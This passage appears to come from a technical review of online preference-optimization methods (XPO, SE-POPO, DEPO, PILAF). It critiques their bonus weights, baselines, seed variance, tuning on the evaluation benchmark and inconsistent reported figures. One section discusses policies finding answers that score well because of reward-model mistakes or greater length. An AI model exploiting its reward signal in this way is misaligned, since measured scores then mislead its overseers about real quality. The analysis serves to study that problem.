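The XPO trial used three iterations of 20,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Its baseline is the same procedure without the exploration bonus, so the trial isolates the bonus's effect better than most do. But it samples both answers from the current policy. This differs from the algorithm in the theorem, and the XPO paper warns against it when β is small.

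The bonus is also tiny, with a weight α of $10^{-5}$ in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third. For one pair, the bonus changes the loss at a rate of α per unit of log-probability, compared with β/2 = 0.05 for the DPO term when training starts, so its effect is about 5,000 times weaker. This ratio somewhat understates the bonus's influence, because the DPO term's effects partly cancel across pairs while the bonus always pushes in the same direction. The theorem also calls for a small weight when there are many comparisons, but it is hard to see how such a weak bonus could produce a gain of two percentage points.

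In the SE-POPO trial, Chen and colleagues used much larger weights. By the same calculation, their bonus starts at about 5% of the strength of the DPO term, and the bonus in their version of XPO starts at 2%. They too set the weight to zero in the third iteration.

They also replaced the reference policy with the newest policy after every iteration, whereas their theory keeps the original one. This weakens the penalty over time. If the learner found the best policy for the same reward $r$ in each of three iterations, the result would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{3\eta r}$, so a nominal β of 0.1 would act like 0.033 relative to the original model. The DPO and XPO baselines in this trial have the same change, so the comparison remains fair, but the policies don't solve the problem in the theorem.

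SE-POPO's bonus lowers the probability of answers that the sampler has already given. In DEPO's practical objective, as printed in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the corresponding term has the opposite sign, so it raises their probability. Dropping the fresh answers from DEPO's theoretical bonus would leave the same sign as in SE-POPO. The printed sign may be a mistake, but if the code follows it, the exploration term encourages the policy to repeat earlier answers.

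### Separating the bonus from fresh data

In the first iteration, every method learns from comparisons between answers that the base model gave before training. The exploration bonus can change how the learner uses these comparisons, but not which answers the labelling model compares. Any advantage a method has at the end of this iteration therefore comes from something other than exploration.

| Method and iteration | Reward, held-out prompts | Reward, AlpacaEval prompts | Average answer length |
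|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, first | −4.50 | −6.02 | 1,645 |
| SE-POPO, first | −4.32 | −5.68 | 1,797 |
| DPO, second | −3.59 | −3.34 | 2,045 |
| SE-POPO, second | −3.15 | −2.45 | 2,302 |
| DPO, third | −2.33 | −0.02 | 2,257 |
| XPO, third | −2.09 | 0.60 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO, third | −2.03 | 0.61 | 2,358 |

The rewards here come from the GRM model, which also supplied the training labels. On both sets of prompts, more than half of SE-POPO's final advantage over DPO was already present after the first iteration. On AlpacaEval prompts, its win rate against the base model led DPO's by 1.9 points after that iteration and by 1.1 at the end. Later iterations start from the earlier policy, so part of the initial advantage may persist.

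The results of XPO's own trial look more like an effect of exploration. On AlpacaEval 2, XPO scores 22.1% after the first iteration and DPO scores 23.3%, but XPO leads by 1.0 points after the second iteration and 2.0 after the third. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, XPO trails by 0.5 points after the first iteration, then leads by 3.1 and 2.3. One would expect this pattern if the bonus helped by improving later comparisons, although the differences are small.

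Continuing to train without a bonus has a much larger effect than adding one. In the SE-POPO trial, two more iterations of DPO raise the reward on held-out prompts by 2.17, about seven times SE-POPO's final advantage of 0.30. On AlpacaEval prompts, the ratio is almost ten. These iterations add new prompts and more training steps as well as fresh answers, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers. Isolating it would require a control model trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps, with all its answers coming from the base model.

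Chen and colleagues tested the source of the second answer separately, using DPO without a bonus. After three iterations, the policy beat the base model 91.2% of the time when both training answers came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the initial model. The printed average rewards are −2.63 for the first setup and −0.02 for the second, but these are probably swapped. They write that comparing against the initial model stopped the policy from improving, and their main results give −0.02 for DPO with two current answers.

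With the order corrected, the source of the second answer changes the reward by 2.61, about four times the effect of SE-POPO's bonus. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an opponent that almost always loses, as in Li and Yan's constructed example. In the PILAF trial, pairing the current policy with the reference policy also gives the lowest reward in all three settings. In two of them, however, this pairing has a better $J$ than drawing both answers from the current policy, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference. Drawing the second answer from the reference policy therefore seems to limit the reward, but its effect on the regularised objective is less clear.

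### Chance and tuning

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* warns that runs with different random seeds can differ by three to four percentage points on the two chat benchmarks, which is more than XPO's leads of 2.0 and 2.3 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a true gain of 2 points with 80% probability would take about nine runs of each method.

Tuning gives the new methods a further advantage. Chen and colleagues tried five bonus weights in the first iteration and chose among them using AlpacaEval, the same benchmark on which they reported results. DPO has no bonus weight to tune. Even if all five weights worked equally well, the best of five runs would on average score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this would add 1.7 points, a substantial share of SE-POPO's 4-point lead. Repeating the run with the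 chosen weight would remove part of this selection effect.

The SE-POPO trial is the closest thing to an independent replication of XPO. In that trial, XPO gains 2.1 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 2.0 in the original trial. But the bonus weight is a hundred times larger than in the original, the reference policy changes after each iteration, and the prompts and labelling model are different. Plain DPO scores 27.3% in one trial and 36.1% in the other, so choices unrelated to the bonus can affect the score more than the bonus does.

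The SE-POPO trial did not reproduce another reported benefit of XPO, which was preventing a loss of mathematical ability. In the original XPO trial, DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.8% after the first iteration to 72.9% after the third, while XPO's stayed near 76%. In the SE-POPO trial, DPO's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 77.6%. Training without an exploration bonus therefore does not always reduce mathematical ability.

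The PILAF trial includes a version of XPO that follows the theorem more closely by taking one answer from the reference policy. Compared with ordinary sampling, its $J$ is better by 0.88 in the iterative setting, better by 0.11 from the overfitted start, and worse by 0.96 with new answers at every step. This version changes both the bonus and the source of the second answer, so we can't tell from these results whether the bonus helps.

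### DEPO's baselines and ablations

The DPO, XPO and SE-POPO baselines in the DEPO trial are probably not new runs, so they probably don't replicate the earlier results. The twelve average rewards for these methods, measured after each of the first two iterations on two prompt sets, all match those of Chen and colleagues to two decimal places. *Data-dependent Exploration* reports ranges of ±0.10 to ±0.37 for these averages, and independent runs that varied this much would almost never agree so closely.

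DEPO's main results use β = 0.03, while Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 for SE-POPO. With β = 0.1, DEPO's average reward on AlpacaEval prompts is 0.59 and its win rate is 92.3%, compared with 0.61 and 92.4% for SE-POPO. DEPO's small lead on these measures therefore disappears when both methods use the same β.

The effect of DEPO's bonus weight is also hard to explain:

| Weight of the bonus | Reward, held-out prompts | Reward, AlpacaEval prompts |
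|---|---|---|
| No bonus (DPO) | −2.36 | −0.02 |
| $\sqrt T/10$ | −3.89 | −1.06 |
| $\sqrt{T/2}$ | −2.33 | −0.57 |
| $\sqrt T$ | −1.94 | 0.66 |
| $2\sqrt T$ | −3.54 | −1.33 |

With the bonus at a tenth of its usual weight, DEPO's rewards fall well below DPO's on both sets, even though a smaller bonus should make DEPO behave more like DPO. The DPO row may have a different β, which could explain part of the drop. If it doesn't, the runs must vary much more than the reported ranges. Only one of the four weights clearly beats DPO on both sets, and the main results use that weight.

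DEPO is the only one of the four trials to measure whether exploration made the comparisons more diverse, but its measurements contradict each other. The paper reports the share of the variation in the ten strongest feature directions, and the effective dimension, which measures how many directions the variation is spread over. For DPO's comparisons, the ten strongest directions contain 69% of the variation, so the effective dimension can't exceed $10/0.69^2\approx21$, or 4% of the 512 features, but the paper reports 73%. For DEPO's comparisons, the limit is 6% and the paper reports 81%. DEPO may still collect more varied comparisons, but these numbers can't support that claim.

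### When the labelling model is also the judge

Chen and colleagues defend using one reward model for both training labels and evaluation. They argue that in practice people would do both the labeling and the evaluating, and that a method shouldn't score lower because the judge's preferences changed after training. This is reasonable if the purpose is to test how efficiently a strategy learns the preferences it can observe.

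The argument is weaker if the purpose is to predict what people would think of the final model. A reward model makes mistakes that people don't, and a strategy that explores widely is more likely to find answers that score well because of those mistakes. Training would then raise the measured reward without improving the answers, and a simulation that uses the reward model as ground truth would count this as success.

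On AlpacaEval prompts, XPO and SE-POPO receive almost equal average rewards from the GRM model, 0.60 and 0.61, but SE-POPO scores 1.9 points higher under the AlpacaEval 2 judge. Both methods score higher than DPO under both judges, which suggests that their gains aren't only due to peculiarities of the GRM model. However, Chen and colleagues chose the bonus weights by AlpacaEval performance, so the AlpacaEval 2 judge isn't independent of the tuning.

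Longer answers could also explain the gain in reward. In the SE-POPO trial, the base model's answers average 1,182 in length on AlpacaEval, and all three methods roughly double this. SE-POPO's answers are 13% longer than DPO's after the second iteration and 4% longer after the third. Chen and colleagues point out that the bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO encourage length by lowering the probability of earlier answers. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but the GRM rewards in the table are uncorrected. Comparing answers of equal length would show how much of the gain in reward remains.

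Even a length-corrected win rate is a poor substitute for policy error. SE-POPO's 8-billion-parameter model scores 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above the 39.3% of a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but few people would conclude that the smaller model is generally as capable. The benchmark also leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a policy can win more often by moving further from it. Reporting reward at equal KL divergence would help, and the PILAF trial does this by plotting reward against KL divergence.

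DEPO's programming experiment uses test cases rather than a learned judge to determine preferences. The learner generates two programs for each problem from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and the one that passes more tests is preferred.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| SE-POPO's inner algorithm, POPO | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
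| DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

These scores are the percentages of held-out problems that each model solves at the first attempt, and they are harder to inflate with style or length. DEPO leads DPO by 4.9, 4.3 and 1.0 points. Exploration should help most where correct programs are rare, but the lead is smallest on the hard problems, where they are rarest. On medium problems, DPO improves on the base model by 10.7 points without any bonus, about 70% of DEPO's 15.0-point improvement.

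The labels in this experiment don't fit the theory well. A program that passes more tests always beats one that passes fewer, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives the worse program some chance of winning. No finite reward difference can make a win certain, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows and never reaches a minimum.

### Measuring reward error and policy error together

None of these four trials reports both the reward-estimation error and the suboptimality gap. The PILAF trial comes closest because it compares gaps, and it already has what it would need to measure reward error. The trained policy determines DPO's implied reward, and the Skywork model supplies the true one. For several answers to the same prompt, an experimenter could calculate

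$$e(x,y)=r^*(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the optimal policy, $e$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. For a policy close to the optimum, the gap is approximately the variance of $e$ over the policy's own answers, divided by 2β and averaged over prompts. This would estimate how far each policy is from the optimum, which can't be determined from the published $J$ values because they only allow comparisons between policies.

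That variance would miss errors on answers the policy rarely gives, including rare good ones. A second test could measure reward error on a fixed set of answers from the reference policy and the policies the other strategies produced. If PILAF had a larger reward error on this set but a smaller gap, its advantage would come from making errors where they do little harm. If both were smaller, it would have learned the reward better.
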